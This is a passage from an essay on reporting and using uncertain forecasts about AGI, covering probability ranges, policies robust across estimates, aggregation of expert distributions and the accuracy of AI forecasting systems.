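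A single number can also hide how someone reached it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warned that averages mislead when the estimates behind them span several orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. She can truthfully say that the risk is probably 1%, or that it is 8.6% on average. The average is the right figure for a decision we can make only once, but she should report both.

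### Giving a range of probabilities

An expert who thinks a single probability is too precise can give a range instead. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. Unlike a range of dates, "20 to 40% by 2030" describes how unsure she is about the probability itself.

The expert with three models might find two other sets of weights as reasonable as her original ones: 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, or 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. Her forecast then ranges from 21% to 38%. If the AI models pass the METR test, she updates each set of weights separately, and the range becomes 38% to 50%. The evidence raises her range and narrows it a little, and she doesn't have to treat any one set of weights as exactly right.

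Giving a range is more honest than saying "30%" when the weights are guesses, but the range can be too wide. Someone who has no idea might want to say "anything from 0 to 100%". No evidence could narrow that range, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 0 or 100%. To learn anything, she has to start with a narrower range.

Wide ranges can also lead to bad decisions. Elga gave an example in a 2010 paper, "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp". In a version about AGI, one bet pays $15 if AGI does *not* arrive by 2030 and loses $10 if it does. A second bet pays $15 if AGI does arrive by then and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both makes $5 whatever happens. But an expert whose probability for AGI by 2030 ranges from 20 to 70% might turn down both, because the first bet loses $2.50 on average at 70% and the second loses $5 on average at 20%. If she rejects them one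 after the other, she gives up a certain $5 profit.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities have replied to this, mostly by proposing rules about planning ahead. It seems sensible for experts on AGI to report a range, so that others can see how firm the estimate is, and to pick a number inside it when a decision requires one.

### Policies that suit many forecasts

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the exact probability. The table gives invented costs, in billions of pounds, for three policies a government might adopt.

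| Policy | Cost without AGI by 2030 | Cost with AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 100 |
| Monitor AI, write contingency plans and prepare retraining schemes | 5 | 45 |
| Redesign schools, welfare and security now | 30 | 30 |

If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 30%, the average cost is 30 for carrying on, 17 for preparing and 30 for redesigning everything. Preparing has the lowest average cost at any probability between about 8% and 62%, so a cabinet whose advisers estimate 20%, 30% and 45% can start preparing without settling on a forecast. AI as Normal Technology similarly recommends addressing extinction risk with policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways sensibly added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

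Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Their RAND review also suggests triggers that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. The best models already succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about a working week, so AI may soon meet the first trigger, and governments should decide beforehand how they will respond.

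Scenario planning still requires rough probabilities, because planners have to decide which scenarios are likely enough to include. They prepare for a war over Taiwan but not for an alien invasion because they think the invasion is far less likely. Experts find it easier to agree on rough probabilities than on precise ones.

Scenarios can also cover what a correct forecast leaves out. Harford retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They may have got the total exactly right, but they never thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A correct date for AGI could be equally unhelpful to a minister who doesn't know whether one company or thousands will control it.

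Even people who agree on both the forecast and the scenarios may make different choices. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently. An expert on AI has no special authority over that choice. When she says "we should pause", her listeners need to know how much of her recommendation comes from her forecast and how much from her values.

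### Objections to this way of speaking

Hedging can make a forecaster impossible to prove wrong. If our expert gives AGI a 30% chance and it arrives in 2029, she can say that she gave it a real chance. If it doesn't arrive, she can say that she thought it unlikely. Both replies would be fair, so her intermediate predictions matter more than her headline forecast. She gave the METR test a 41% chance, and if she makes thirty such predictions a year, critics will soon be able to check her record. If someone says "it's very uncertain" and predicts nothing else, it is reasonable to suspect her of playing safe.

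A 50% probability is also a definite claim, and a person who wants to sound neutral can't use it for every question. If she gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 because she has no idea when it will arrive, she should by the same reasoning give it 50% by 2040. Together, those answers imply that AGI has no chance of arriving between those dates, which is a more precise claim than her ignorance supports. Similarly, she can't give 50% each to success by scaling alone, success by scaling with modest changes, and failure of current approaches, because the total would be 150%.

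The most damaging misuse of uncertainty is to treat it as a reason for whatever one already wanted to do. A minister might argue for waiting because the experts disagree, while a campaigner might argue for stopping everything because nobody can rule out disaster. In the cost table, waiting is best only if the probability is below 8%, and the most drastic policy is best only if it is above 62%. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify either position. Each requires a fairly confident forecast or a different estimate of the costs.

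It can still be reasonable to guard against something that probably won't happen. Few people, for example, would board a plane with a one in three chance of crashing. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks that without any slowdown there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. He wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). One might think his estimate is much too high, but if it is right, the fact that such a system probably won't arrive within a year is no objection to his proposal.

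This reasoning becomes dangerous when the probability is tiny and the harm is described as limitless. *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to Pascal's wager, in which even the smallest chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. A person who argues this way has stopped using her forecast, because she would reach the same conclusion whether the probability was 1% or 0.01%.

### Why to ask for distributions

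Journalists usually ask experts what year AGI will arrive. An answer of "2040" could be the expert's median, the year she thinks most likely, or a year by which she is fairly confident AGI will have arrived. Asking for the probability that AGI arrives by 2030, by 2040 and by 2060, and the probability that it never does, removes the ambiguity.

Distributions are also much easier to combine than single dates. Suppose four experts predict AGI in 2030, 2035, 2040 and 2500. The average is 2151, a date that none of them would defend. If a fifth expert says 4000, the average jumps to 2521. But if all five give the probability of AGI by 2040, the fifth expert can't move the average by more than 20 percentage points, because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%.

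Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that this problem is common in practice. In data collected over decades from experts in several fields, the errors of single-number forecasts had fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more frequent than under a bell curve. With such errors, the average may never settle on a stable value, however many people take part. Adding experts or making the panel more diverse made the combined forecast worse. When experts gave probabilities instead, larger and more diverse panels did better, and better still when the organisers gave more weight to experts who had performed well. Taking the median date instead of the average would remove the absurd results in my example, but Cooke doubts that any way of combining single-number forecasts works well on data like these.

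Experts can still be overprecise when they give a distribution. People are less overconfident about yes-or-no claims than about ranges, so asking "How likely is AGI by 2035?" probably works better than asking "What range of years are you 80% sure of?" An interviewer could also ask the expert to imagine that AGI arrived ten years after the latest date in her range, and to explain why. If she can easily explain it, her range was too narrow.

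### What AI forecasting systems can add

Experts may soon get much of their help with such questions from AI. An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that gives it research tools and advice on how to divide up the work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system started three sub-agents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and within five it gave a probability of 7%, with reasons. Superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

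On ordinary questions about politics, economics and similar topics, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier and small enough that it could easily be chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings, so Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* slightly overstates AI's performance when it claims that AI now equals or beats top humans. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't compete. He works with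 a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament results support him.

Combining more systems doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. All 274 systems in Wilson's tournament combined did far worse than the best ten. Many systems also run on the same few models, so ten similar forecasts about AGI may be closer to one independent forecast than to ten.

AI has not yet proved it can make the forecasts that would help most with AGI. Policymakers need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a disaster would be if governments did or did not require safety tests. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, the forecasting company Cassi disputes that this is still a problem and says it already sells conditional forecasts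 to institutions, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy causes. If governments required tests only once AI had become dangerous, disasters would be more common where there were tests, even if the tests helped. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

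AI systems have also been poor at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis counts, they were badly wrong, although a single 5% event is only weak evidence against them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may be a field where the usual method, starting from how often similar things have happened, does worse than trusting one big idea such as scaling laws. Or the separate misses may all follow from one large mistake about the pace of progress. Telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would lead to.

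The forecast about colds may contain a version of this problem. The system's explanation described halving colds "without transformative AI acceleration" as an extraordinarily high bar, but the question didn't rule out such acceleration. If the 7% leaves out the possibility of AGI before 2040, it is a forecast for a narrower question than the one asked, and a user who read only the number couldn't tell.

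For now, these systems are most useful for the short-term parts of a forecast like the one with three models. They can estimate how likely a company is to automate half of its research by next December, and answer ten wordings of the same question to show how much the wording matters. They could also monitor many small harms. Harford describes a new project that uses AI forecasters and covers losses from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can check its forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. Nobody has tested whether AI can forecast decades ahead, so experts will have to choose and defend the weights themselves.
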